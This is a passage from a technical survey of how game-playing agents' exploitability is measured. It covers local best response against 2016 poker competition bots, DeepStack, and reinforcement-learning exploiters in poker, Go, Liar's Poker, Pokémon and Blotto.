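If the bot folds, LBR takes the pot. Otherwise, LBR either wins the pot and the $a$ chips the bot adds to match the raise, or loses the $c+a$ chips it just put in. LBR calculates the value of each bet size on a fixed list this way and picks the option with the highest value. If no option is worth more than 0, it folds.

Here is one decision in full. All five public cards are out, the pot is 10 chips and LBR has nothing to call. The bot's range consists of ten equally likely hands, and LBR's hand beats four of them, so $w$ is 0.4 and checking is worth 4 chips. If LBR bets 10, the bot will fold six of the ten hands, including three that would have won. LBR beats only one of the four hands that call, so $f$ is 0.6 and $w'$ is 0.25. The bet is worth

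$$0.6\cdot 10 + 0.4\,(0.25\cdot 20 - 0.75\cdot 10) = 6 - 1 = 5.$$

LBR therefore bluffs, even though it will lose three times out of four when the bot calls. The size of the bet also matters, because if the bot folded the same six hands to a bet of 20, the bet would be worth only 3 chips, less than a check.

These values are estimates. The formula treats every reply except a fold as a call, although the bot might raise, and it ignores all later betting, including LBR's own. LBR makes a new estimate at its next turn.

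### Why LBR's winnings are a lower bound

LBR's estimates can be badly wrong without invalidating the test. Its action depends on its own cards, the public cards, the betting and the bot's fixed strategy, but never on the cards the bot actually holds. It is therefore playing a legal poker strategy. Call it $\lambda_1$ in the first seat and $\lambda_2$ in the second, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the bot's strategies in the two seats. Then

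$$\tfrac12\bigl[u_2(\sigma_1,\lambda_2)+u_1(\lambda_1,\sigma_2)\bigr] \le \tfrac12\Bigl[\max_{\tau_2}u_2(\sigma_1,\tau_2)+\max_{\tau_1}u_1(\tau_1,\sigma_2)\Bigr].$$

The left side is LBR's winnings per hand when the players alternate seats. The right side is a best response's winnings, which equal the bot's exploitability averaged over the seats. Each maximum on the right covers every legal strategy, including LBR's, so it is at least as large as the matching term on the left.

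The proof does not depend on how LBR picks its actions. A version with longer lookahead, or with a different estimate of later play or list of bets, is also a legal strategy, so its winnings are a lower bound too. A researcher can therefore try several versions on the same bot and keep the highest result, as Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) did in *DeepStack*.

The bound applies to LBR's expected winnings, but an experiment gives only its average winnings over a limited number of hands. In a lucky run, that average could exceed the bot's true exploitability, and keeping the highest of several noisy results makes this slightly more likely. This hardly matters for the 2016 competition bots, because LBR won thousands of mbb/g against them with margins of error below 170.

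### Access and cost

LBR needs the bot's probability for every action with every hand it might hold, in any situation that comes up. Match records do not contain these probabilities, so Lisý and Bowling needed help from the bots' developers.

Some bots make this harder by translating unfamiliar bets at random, so a single query does not give their true probabilities. Lisý and Bowling query the bot many times in the same situation and average the answers. An independent query determines what the bot does, so LBR learns nothing about how the bot translated the bet on that occasion, and LBR's winnings remain a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

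They asked the teams behind the top three no-limit bots of 2016, but only those behind Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third, could help before the paper's deadline. The missing bot was the winner, which Brown and Sandholm (2016) describe in *Baby Tartanian8*. They computed its strategy with about two million core-hours on a supercomputer. The strategy filled 16 terabytes, but the competition allowed only 200 gigabytes, so they *purified* it by making the bot always take one fixed action in each situation after the first betting round, instead of randomising.

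Lisý and Bowling expected purification to make the bot highly exploitable. A likely reason is that each action by a purified bot can rule out many hands, because the range update assigns probability zero to every hand with which the bot would have acted differently.

The amount of computation LBR needs depends mainly on how many bet sizes it considers. With $n$ sizes, a hand takes up to $1{,}326n + 1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, because LBR may have to look up the bot's reply to each size with each possible hand. For the longest list in the experiments, with 56 bets, the factor is about 74,000. With the same list, the factor is only about 57 for bots that solve the rest of the hand during play, because they calculate their strategy for all their possible hands at once.

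Lisý and Bowling used a cluster of 24-core machines, each running 10 to 20 copies of LBR at a time. A batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and generally up to eight hours with 56 bets. A test of 100,000 hands could take 800 hours if the batches ran one after another, but they are independent and can run in parallel. This is a lot of computation for a poker match, but far less than a pass through the full game would need.

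### Bots that ignore their cards

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on three rule-based bots whose actions don't depend on their cards. One always calls, another calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, and the third picks a random legal action. In some tests, LBR used its method in all four betting rounds, while in others it only checked or called in the first two. The table gives its winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals.

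| LBR's options | Rounds where LBR chooses | Always call | Half call, half raise | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 0 | 7,100 ± 500 | 15,700 ± 400 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 0 | 16,200 ± 300 | 2,200 ± 700 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | All four | 34,000 ± 500 | 23,100 ± 500 | 39,100 ± 600 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 49,000 ± 400 | 24,400 ± 600 | 80,700 ± 700 |

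The always-call bot is the most informative because its exploitability is known to be about 50,000 mbb/g. The best response goes all-in after the last card with the better half of its hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it gains an average of $\tfrac12(\tfrac34-\tfrac14)\cdot 200$, or 50 big blinds a hand.

LBR won only 34,000 when it could bet from the start. Against a bot that never folds or raises, $f$ and $c$ are 0 and $w'$ equals $w$, so the value of a bet simplifies to

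$$U(a) = wP + (2w-1)a.$$

This grows with $a$ whenever $w$ is above one half, so LBR goes all-in the first time it is even a slight favourite, often with several public cards still to come.

Waiting can gain much more than betting now. Suppose LBR has a 60% chance of winning with one card to come, and that card will move the chance to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. Each player has 200 big blinds left, and the pot is small enough to ignore. Going all-in now gains $(2\cdot 0.6-1)\cdot 200 = 40$ big blinds on average. Waiting for the card, and betting only if the chance rises to 90%, gains $0.8\cdot 200 = 160$ big blinds half the time, for an average of 80. LBR doesn't count this extra gain because it values a check as if nobody would bet again.

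Lisý and Bowling call this behaviour greedy. Their simple remedy is to forbid LBR from betting early. When it had to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49,000 mbb/g. If it may bet only in the last round, it wins the full 50,000 in expectation.

The half-raising bot puts money into the pot even when LBR hasn't bet, so LBR profits even when it can only fold or call. Lisý and Bowling judged this bot less exploitable overall than the always-call bot, since its raises force LBR to fold or commit chips before many cards have been dealt. The random bot lost the most. Facing an all-in bet, it can only fold or call, so it folds half the time, even with hands that are almost certain to win.

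Waiting does not always help, though. When LBR could only fold or call, making it call through the first two rounds cut its winnings against the random bot from 15,700 to 2,200.

Moravčík and colleagues also ran LBR against a bot that checks when it can and folds to any bet. LBR won the full 750 mbb/g when it could bet in at least one later round, but only 250 when it could not bet at all. In the second case, the bot still loses 500 by folding its small blind, but as the big blind it checks to the end and breaks even on average, so its mean loss over the two positions is 250.

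### The competition bots of 2016

The main tests covered four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the University of Alberta's Hyperborean entries from 2013 and 2014, and the 2016 versions of Slumbot and Act1. All four solved an abstraction with CFR and translated bets outside the abstraction into bets within it.

For each setting, LBR and the bot played 50,000 deals twice, swapping seats, for a total of 100,000 hands. To further reduce the effect of luck, Lisý and Bowling scored each hand by its average result over all the cards the bot could have held after the same betting. Together, the two techniques narrowed the confidence intervals by about 20%.

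The longest list had 56 bets. One was all-in, and the other 55 were fractions of the pot, starting at 5%, with each 15% larger than the one before, up to about 95 times the pot. If a fraction was not a legal bet, LBR evaluated the minimum bet or all-in instead. A shorter list contained only the sizes in the bot's own abstraction, which were known for the two Hyperborean entries. The full results, from the workshop version of Lisý and Bowling, are again in mbb/g.

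| LBR's options | Rounds where LBR chooses | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Sizes in the bot's abstraction | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
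| 56 bets | All four | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

With 56 bets in the last two rounds, LBR won at least 3,302 mbb/g from every bot. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, less than a quarter of what even Act1, the bot that lost the least, lost to LBR. The 95% confidence interval for Act1's loss starts at 3,180, and only half of the 5% error lies below it, so Lisý and Bowling could say with 97.5% confidence that each bot's exploitability was above that figure. The limit programs of 2010 had lost at most 422 mbb/g to a best response. The difference is probably due in part to no-limit pots, which can grow much larger and so make mistakes lose more.

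Even with only folds and calls, LBR won between 407 and 1,048 mbb/g over the four rounds, at least eight times what a strong professional hopes to win. Its profit came entirely from calling when the bot's range was weak enough and folding otherwise.

The competition results had not revealed losses on this scale. All the matches among the top three bots of 2016 ended within 24 mbb/g. Slumbot lost 12 ± 10 mbb/g to Baby Tartanian8, and Act1 lost an average of 17 ± 14 mbb/g to the other two.

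The gaps were so small that an error in dealing the cards changed the ranking. In the instant-runoff event, which eliminates the weakest remaining bot in each round, the organisers ran extra matches to separate the leaders, but a mistake in setting the random numbers gave all these matches the same sequence of cards. Baby Tartanian8 came third in the first announced results. After new matches, it came first, ahead of Slumbot and Act1, and *ACPC 2016* (Waugh, 2016) describes the new order as statistically significant.

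### Why more bets sometimes won less

Letting LBR use the 56 bets from the first round onward cut its winnings against the two Hyperborean entries to about an eighth. Its winnings fell from 3,763 to 763 mbb/g against Slumbot and from 3,302 to 2,429 against Act1. Against both Hyperborean entries, LBR did worse with 56 bets in every round than when it could not bet at all.

Timbers and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of LBR, since a player with 56 bets can still do everything that a player limited to folding and calling can do. Extra options can't make a true best response worse. But LBR picks the option with the highest *estimated* value, so a new option with an inflated estimate can displace a better one.

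Against the always-call bot, this happens because LBR bets heavily before seeing later cards and actions. Against bots that do fold, an early bet may also end the hand while the pot is still small. In the worked decision above, the bluff was worth 5 chips and a check 4. If the same choice came up in the second betting round, the bluff would end the hand six times out of ten, for a pot of 10 chips. A check might let the pot grow to 100 chips by the last round. If the bot then made a mistake worth a tenth of the pot, it would lose ten chips instead of one. Moravčík and colleagues give this as the reason LBR sometimes wins more when it does not bet in the early rounds.

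Moravčík and colleagues also report a test in which LBR could use the 56 bets only in the second round and could only fold or call afterwards. It won 983 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, 1,227 from Slumbot and 847 from Act1, a third or less of what it won when it could use the same bets in the last two rounds.

These reversals are consistent with the rule that adding opponents to a class never lowers class-relative exploitability. Each setting produces a single strategy against a given bot, so a list of 56 bets does not let LBR choose among all the strategies that use those bets. The class is the set of settings that have been tried, and the result to report is the best among them. For Slumbot, that is the 4,020 mbb/g LBR won with only pot-sized and all-in bets.

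Lisý and Bowling noted that LBR could look further ahead with much more computation. More lookahead does not always help, however. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) found that a related exploiter with a deeper search sometimes exploited an early mistake and so missed a much larger one later. Waiting does not always help either, and it no longer helped LBR against the newer version of Slumbot that they tested.

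### Which abstraction caused the losses

Lisý and Bowling separated the effects of merged hands and missing bet sizes by controlling which bets LBR could make. If LBR uses only bet sizes in the bot's abstraction, the bot never has to translate a bet and has a computed strategy for every situation it reaches. Any loss must then come from the merged hands or from the bot not having fully solved its abstract game. Lisý and Bowling considered the second cause minor because recent competition bots had generally solved their abstract games well.

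With those bets alone, LBR won 4,743 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013. Using the 56 bets, most of which the bot had to translate, raised this to 5,062, somewhat more than the margins of error would explain. Against Hyperborean 2014, the figure went from 4,789 to 4,675, which is no clear change. Almost everything LBR won from these two bots therefore came from how they merged hands.

A small example shows how merging hands loses a bot money even when it folds the right proportion of them. The last card has been dealt, the pot is 10 chips, and the bot is equally likely to hold a hand that beats LBR's or one that loses to it. A check is worth 5 chips to LBR. If LBR instead bets 10 against a bot that can tell the two hands apart, the bot calls with the better hand and folds the worse. LBR wins the pot half the time and loses its bet half the time, so the bet is worth 0.

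If the bot's abstraction merges the two hands, the bot has to play them the same way. Suppose it calls half the time with each. It still folds half the time overall, but LBR now wins half of the calls, and the bet is worth

$$0.5\cdot 10 + 0.5\,(0.5\cdot 20 - 0.5\cdot 10) = 7.5.$$

The bot has turned a bet that LBR should not make into one that earns 2.5 chips more than a check.

An equilibrium of the abstract game offers no protection here, because LBR used the same bets but could tell all the hands apart.

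The evidence for Slumbot and Act1 is less direct because Lisý and Bowling did not know exactly which bet sizes the two bots' abstractions included. But almost every abstraction includes a pot-sized bet and all-in, and LBR won 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot and 2,597 mbb/g from Act1 using only those two sizes. Against each of the four bots, LBR achieved about four fifths or more of its best result with these two bets.

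A bot with a short list of bets may still be exploitable, because these tests compare only the losses that LBR can find. A cleverer exploiter might gain more from unfamiliar bets. LBR itself beat a bot that merged no hands, but only by making bets that the bot's abstraction lacked. Lisý and Bowling concluded that bots would need a fundamentally different approach to come close to equilibrium in full no-limit hold'em. Within months, DeepStack used such an approach, and LBR could not beat it.

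### Act1 and Slumbot

Slumbot finished above Act1 in the 2016 competition and beat it in their direct match, but LBR's largest win was 4,020 mbb/g against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1. Moravčík and colleagues use the two bots to show how little can be learned about exploitability from match results. They describe the bots as statistically indistinguishable in direct play, within 20 mbb/g of each other, although Waugh had called the final order significant. They also state that Act1 is 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable by LBR, but the highest losses in their table differ by only 718.

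The two results are compatible because Slumbot followed a fixed strategy aimed at equilibrium, and neither bot searched for the other's weaknesses. Slumbot could therefore win by doing slightly better in common situations, even while having larger weaknesses of its own. LBR could find some of those weaknesses because it computes the range of hands behind every action.

Act1 probably did better than Slumbot mostly because of how it groups hands. When LBR used pot-sized and all-in bets, which both bots' abstractions very likely contain, Act1 lost 1,423 mbb/g less than Slumbot. When LBR could use all 56 bets in the last two rounds, the difference shrank to 461 mbb/g.

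Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable bot in their experiments, and they argue that a strategy that does substantially better against LBR is likely to be closer to equilibrium. But the ranking depends on how LBR plays. With 56 bets from the first round, LBR won 2,429 mbb/g from Act1 and 763 from Slumbot. Each bot's true exploitability is at least as high as LBR's best result against it, but nobody knows how much higher, so Act1 could still be more exploitable than Slumbot.

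## Exploiters trained by reinforcement learning

LBR's main weakness is that it values the rest of a hand by a fixed rule, based on the assumption that both players will check and call to the end. With *reinforcement learning*, an exploiter can instead learn those values by playing the bot many times, trying different actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. Timbers and colleagues used this method to build approximate best response (ABR), an exploiter that needs no poker knowledge. ABR works in any two-player zero-sum game where a computer can store the list of hands the opponent might hold.

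### A game with one fixed player

When the bot's strategy is fixed, the exploiter faces a one-player problem, because the bot's actions become chance events like the deal of the cards. A reinforcement learner that solves this problem has found a best response to the bot.

If the first player in Kuhn poker bets every king and every jack, an exploiter holding the queen loses one chip by folding to a bet and breaks even on average by calling. After a few dozen hands, a learner with no knowledge of bluffing will estimate that calling does better than folding, and it will start calling every time.

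A learner may stop too early or converge to a poor strategy. Its final strategy is still legal, so its expected winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, for the same reason that LBR's are.

### How ABR works

ABR combines LBR's range update with the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. ABR's neural network estimates the value of a situation and the probability that each action is the right one. Before acting, ABR runs many simulations of how the game might continue.

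Each simulation begins by drawing a hand for the bot from its exact range, which ABR calculates in the same way as LBR. Play then continues from there. On the bot's turns, ABR looks up the bot's strategy for the sampled hand and draws an action from it. On its own turns, ABR picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in the simulations so far, and $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it. $N$ is the number of visits to this situation, $N_a$ is the number of those visits in which the search chose $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the network but that the search has rarely tried.

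A simulation stops when the game ends or when it reaches a situation the search has not visited before. In the second case, the network estimates the situation's value. ABR then updates its averages and starts another simulation with a newly drawn hand. After the last simulation, ABR chooses its real action according to how often the search picked each one.

These games also train the network. Its parameters $\theta$ change so as to reduce

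$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the predicted result, $z$ is the actual result, $p$ is the network's probabilities and $\pi$ is the share of simulations that chose each action. The first term improves the value estimates. The second makes the network imitate the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network then makes the next searches better.

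ABR's simulations draw the bot's hand from its range, even though the computer running the match has the real cards in memory. If the simulations started from those cards, ABR's actions would depend on information a legal player cannot see. In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the exploiter holds the queen and faces a bet from a perfect player, who has the king three times in four and the jack otherwise. Calling and folding both lose one chip on average. An exploiter that saw the card would call against the jack and fold to the king, losing only a quarter of a chip on average, and the test would wrongly show a large weakness in the perfect player's strategy.

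An exploiter that ignored the range would be legal but weak. Timbers and colleagues point out that the usual form of this search does not draw hands from the exact range and is not guaranteed to reach a best response, even with unlimited simulations. In the Kuhn example, a search that treated the jack and king as equally likely would call every bet, even against a player who never bluffs.

ABR needs to query the bot's strategy constantly. If the bot is slow, a second network can learn to imitate it and replace it during the simulations. An inaccurate imitation makes ABR play worse, but ABR's winnings against the real bot are still a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

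### Tests with known answers

Timbers and colleagues first tried ABR on strategies whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who picks legal actions at random, ABR won 98% of what a best response wins in Leduc poker and at least 95% in three sizes of the card game Goofspiel. It did about as well on small maps of Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive.

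They also tested strategies produced by ten rounds of CFR+, which react sensibly to the state of the game but still have weaknesses. ABR won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a best response would win against these strategies. Such percentages are less useful for stronger strategies, because when exploitability is small, even a small error is a large share of it.

The next table compares ABR and LBR in limit hold'em, measured in mbb/g. The original figures add the two seats together, so the figures in the table are half as large.

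| Bot | ABR | LBR | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always call | 1,135 | 1,155 | 1,165 |
| Random action | 3,980 | 2,845 | 4,400 |

LBR wins 99% of the possible amount from the always-call bot because its assumption about later play is true of that bot. Against a random bot, which may fold or raise later, LBR wins only 65% of the possible amount, compared with 90% for ABR.

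The 2020 version of the paper reported 98.9% for ABR against the random bot but only 69% against the always-call bot, with the same results for LBR. ABR's share of the always-call bot's losses rose by 28 percentage points between versions, although the bot is one of the simplest possible and had not changed.

In no-limit hold'em, ABR won 49,700 mbb/g from the always-call bot, slightly more than LBR's best result of 49,000. Against the bot that calls half the time and otherwise raises, ABR won 47,900, about twice LBR's 24,400. Lisý and Bowling had restricted LBR's early betting by hand, but ABR needed no such restriction.

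ABR needs far more computation than LBR. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's machine-learning chips to play games and four to train the network, for 100,000 training steps of 2,048 examples each. In Leduc poker, according to the 2020 version, ABR took 150 seconds to approximate an answer that can be calculated exactly in 30 microseconds. Small games are therefore useful mainly for checking that ABR works.

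### Slumbot and Go

Timbers and colleagues used Slumbot 2016 as a strong opponent. They had to reconstruct it from data files supplied by its developer, Eric Jackson, with newer code and settings that he thought best matched the original. ABR, which could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, won 1,259 mbb/g against the reconstruction.

That is more than LBR won from the original bot when LBR chose its actions in all four betting rounds. But it is less than a third of the 4,020 mbb/g LBR won when it used the same bets as ABR and had to check or call in the first two rounds. ABR could also have played that way but did not learn to. The reconstruction may differ from the original bot, which would account for some of the gap. Another likely cause is that waiting helps only an exploiter that can already profit from later mistakes, so it brings little benefit early in training.

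In Go, Timbers and colleagues tested ABR against two AlphaZero-style agents they had trained. One learned to value positions from the final results of games, and the other from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second agent won about 77% of the games between them, but ABR won roughly 40% of its games against the second agent and only 20% against the first. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the first agent, though weaker in direct play, was less exploitable.

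These win rates cannot support that conclusion. An exact copy of either agent would win half its games against the original, averaged over the two colours, so a best response must win at least half. ABR had not yet reached this bound, which a copy reaches without training, so its results show only which agent was harder for it to learn to beat.

Timbers and colleagues then trained ABR in stages, first against an agent that ran one simulation per move, then against the same agent with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. ABR's win rate rose to around 90%. The 2020 version of the paper traced ABR's wins to the scoring at the end of the game. ABR needed longer training when the agent searched more.

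### How hard an exploit is to learn

Training an exploiter also shows how its winnings grow over time. Timbers and colleagues suggest using this to judge how hard a strategy's flaws are to find. In their example from Leduc poker, always folding loses exactly 1 chip per hand to a best response, and a strategy from seven rounds of CFR+ loses 1.01. ABR learned to exploit the folding player much sooner.

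Let $w_L(\sigma,n)$ be the highest expected winnings that learner $L$ reaches against strategy $\sigma$ within $n$ training games. The smallest $n$ at which $w_L$ passes a chosen level measures how hard it is for $L$ to win that much.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. When the first player in Kuhn poker bluffs with every jack, calling with the queen beats folding by one chip on average. Each call wins or loses two chips, so it takes about 16 calls for the advantage to reach twice the standard error. If she bluffs with 40% of her jacks, slightly more than the correct third, the advantage falls to a seventh of a chip and the number of calls needed rises to 640. A strategy that loses its chips through many small mistakes can therefore take much longer to exploit than one that loses the same total through a single large mistake.

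Difficulty matters in practice because real opponents rarely get to play millions of hands against a strategy. However, $w_L$ depends on the learner as much as on the strategy. The same Go agents were much easier to beat when ABR trained in stages. A slow learning curve for one learner therefore does not rule out that another could learn faster. Also, once someone has found an exploit, anybody can copy it.

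Using a learned exploiter to help train the strategy creates a further risk. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) train a strategy together with a network that predicts best responses to it. Training updates the strategy to lower its estimated exploitability and the network to raise that estimate. The strategy could lower the estimate by becoming difficult for that particular network to exploit, without becoming much safer against other opponents.

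### Liar's Poker

Researchers now often train a standard reinforcement learner as an exploiter instead of building something like ABR. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Reasoning* to test Solly, their program for a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player receives three random digits from 1 to 3. Players bid on how often a digit appears in all hands combined, and each must raise the bid or challenge it. Once all the others have challenged, the bidder may make one new bid. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays one unit to each if it was not.

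The exploiters were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to predict each action's future reward and take the action with the highest prediction. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate network for each seat against a frozen copy of Solly. Each network had three layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps. In the three-player game, two copies of Solly filled the other seats.

A version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps lost about 1.0 unit per round to the three-player exploiters, where 2 is the most a player can win. Later versions lost about 0.25. The exploiters did about equally well in all three seats. In the two-player game, an exploiter won 0.12 ± 0.03 units per hand from Solly over 1,000 hands. Experienced human players, most of them former Wall Street traders, won 0.04 ± 0.10 over 100 hands, too few to tell whether they did worse than the exploiter.

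The exploiters' winnings show that Solly has weaknesses, since a copy of Solly would only break even against it on average. The size of those weaknesses is much less certain. Solly trained on billions of hands, over a thousand times as much experience as an exploiter's million steps. Dewey and colleagues tried a network with layers four times as wide and found no stronger exploit, but they do not report trying much longer training or a learner that searches. The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 could mean that Solly became less exploitable, or that its remaining mistakes became too subtle for a DQN to learn to exploit in a million steps.

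A low score would also mean less in the three-player game, even if the exploiters were perfect, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees little there.

### Pokémon

In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) tested a Pokémon agent with an exploiter that searches but does no training of its own. In the official doubles format, each player secretly picks four Pokémon from a team of six, and the players choose moves simultaneously. On each turn, the agent builds a table of estimated payoffs for pairs of moves, solves it with CFR, and draws its move from the resulting probabilities.

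For comparison, Yu replaced CFR with decoupled UCT, a search method in which each side separately favours the moves that have worked best so far. This method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The UCT version won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the CFR version, so the two were about equally strong.

The exploiter is a form of local best response. It sees the agent's move probabilities but not the move drawn, and picks the reply with the highest expected payoff according to the agent's own payoff table. When the players choose their teams or replace fainted Pokémon, it plays as the agent would. Yu tested three ways for the agent to use the solved probabilities: following them exactly, always taking the most likely move, and sharpening them by squaring each one and rescaling. Each cell in the results table covers 256 games, with a margin of error of roughly five or six percentage points.

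| How the agent picks its move | Exploiter's wins against CFR | Exploiter's wins against decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 49.6% | 83.6% |
| Sharpened mix | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Always the likeliest move | 77.7% | 74.6% |

The 34-point difference in the first row is a clear example of a weakness that did not show up in direct games. The CFR agent also lost its protection when it stopped randomising.

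The 49.6% is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. CFR had solved each payoff table almost perfectly, so an exploiter using the same table could gain only 0.0003 per decision on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Such an exploiter cannot find mistakes in the table itself, such as a good reply that the agent left out or a position that the agent's network overvalues. Yu reports that the network is too optimistic early in the game. An equilibrium of a poker abstraction looks safe for the same reason when its only opponents use the same abstraction.

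To make its calculations conservative, the agent assumes that the opponent knows its reserves and how it has distributed its Pokémon's stats. An exploiter that reads the agent's payoff table benefits from this information, which a real opponent would not fully have. The exploiter's 83.6% win rate is therefore a bound for opponents who can see the agent's team, and a legal best response might win less. Both versions of the agent gave away the same information, so it does not by itself explain why one lost so much more than the other.

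### Blotto and negative exploitability

A poorly trained exploiter can give a result that is plainly impossible. Kubíček and colleagues tested their method for continuous actions in a sequential version of Blotto. On each turn, both players secretly commit some of their resources to a base, and whoever commits more wins it. The players learn who won the base but not how much their opponent committed. The player with more bases at the end wins the game.

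Kubíček and colleagues estimated exploitability by training exploiters with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a strategy in small steps. Some estimates were negative, which they explain by noting that PPO gives only a lower bound. LBR also gave a negative figure for their no-limit hold'em strategy.

True exploitability is never negative when it covers both seats. If $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the trained exploiters, the estimate is

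$$u_1(\hat\tau_1,\sigma_2) + u_2(\sigma_1,\hat\tau_2).$$

If $\hat\tau_1=\sigma_1$ and $\hat\tau_2=\sigma_2$, this estimate is $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)+u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$, which is 0 in a zero-sum game. A negative estimate therefore means the exploiters did worse than copies of the strategies they were supposed to beat, as ABR did at first in Go.

The exploiters had plenty of time, since they trained for up to 12 hours, while training the strategies themselves took less than four. The form of their strategy was not an obvious obstacle either. Each exploiter drew its bid from a single bell curve, which can become very narrow, and a best response never needs to randomise. A more likely problem is that training in small steps can settle on a locally good bid even when a distant bid would earn much more. Kubíček and colleagues describe this problem in a simpler game, where their own method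 could miss one of two good actions if all its bell curves started on the wrong side.

Counting a copy of the target among the exploiters would replace every negative estimate with 0, but it would not make the estimates much more informative. A small positive estimate could come from a perfect exploiter facing a nearly safe strategy, or from an exploiter that finds only a tenth of a strategy's losses. While developing ABR, Timbers and colleagues found it particularly useful to run it on simple bots with known exploitability. This can expose a broken exploiter, but one that beats simple bots may still miss most of what a stronger strategy loses, as ABR probably did against Slumbot.

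## What a failed attack shows, and how exploitability can be bounded from above

An exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on a strategy's exploitability. If the exploiter loses 300 mbb/g, the bound is −300, which holds for every strategy and so gives no information about this one. This applies to both LBR and trained exploiters such as ABR. Showing that a strategy is safe requires an upper bound on its exploitability, which has to cover every possible opponent.

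### One bot, three results

Lisý and Bowling also ran LBR against a bot that merges no hands. Its abstraction simplifies only the betting, allowing a fold, a call, a pot-sized bet and all-in, so the bot has to translate any other bet into one of these. Its makers gave each player 100 big blinds instead of 200 to keep the computation manageable. Even so, the strategy fills almost two terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute, according to Moravčík and colleagues.

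As long as the opponent also keeps to those few bets, the game is small enough for an exact best response. The same bot therefore has three results:

| Opponent | Winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| LBR with the bot's own bet sizes | −536 ± 87 |
| Best response with the bot's own bet sizes | 90 |
| LBR with 56 bet sizes | 2,403 ± 87 |

Using the bot's own bet sizes, LBR did 626 mbb/g worse than a best response. It probably lost so much because it ignores later betting, a serious mistake against a bot that plays its small game almost perfectly. This test alone gave no sign that the bot could be beaten.

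The 90 mbb/g figure is exact, but only for opponents who use the same few bets. Against other bets, the bot lost more than three times what it would lose by folding every hand. LBR still won 1,849 mbb/g when it used only the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot instead of all 56 sizes. Lisý and Bowling also tested a version of the bot that translates bets at random, and LBR won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g against it.

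### How DeepStack avoids translation

DeepStack, the program by Moravčík and colleagues that beat professionals, stores no complete strategy and never has to treat one bet as another. During a hand, it keeps track of its own range and, for each hand the opponent could hold, roughly the most the opponent could expect to earn by reaching the current point with that hand.

On its turn, DeepStack sets up a small game that starts from the actual situation, solves it with CFR, picks an action and discards the solution. If the opponent has just bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, the small game starts with 600 chips in the pot, whether or not DeepStack would make that bet itself.

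The second list keeps these separate solutions consistent. In the small game, the opponent may stop at once with any hand and take the amount listed for it. He will play on only with hands that can earn more, so the solver looks for a strategy that gives no hand more than its listed amount. After acting, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the listed amounts with those it has just computed for the action it took. It also replaces the amounts in a similar way when a new public card is dealt. It doesn't need to update either list when the opponent bets.

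In the first two betting rounds, solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round. Beyond that point, a neural network trained on millions of random poker situations estimates what each hand is worth. The lookahead is also limited to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This leaves about ten million decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

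### LBR against DeepStack

Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against DeepStack in four settings and reported results for the bot with unmerged hands in the same settings. All figures are LBR's winnings in mbb/g. DeepStack played with the usual stacks of 200 big blinds.

| LBR's options | Bot with unmerged hands | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in all four rounds | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
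| 56 bets, last two rounds | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets in the second round, then fold or call | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

Only the last two settings separate the bots, because they include bets that the older bot has to translate. The last setting targets the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its neural network, and LBR lost there too. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large weaknesses LBR found in earlier bots.

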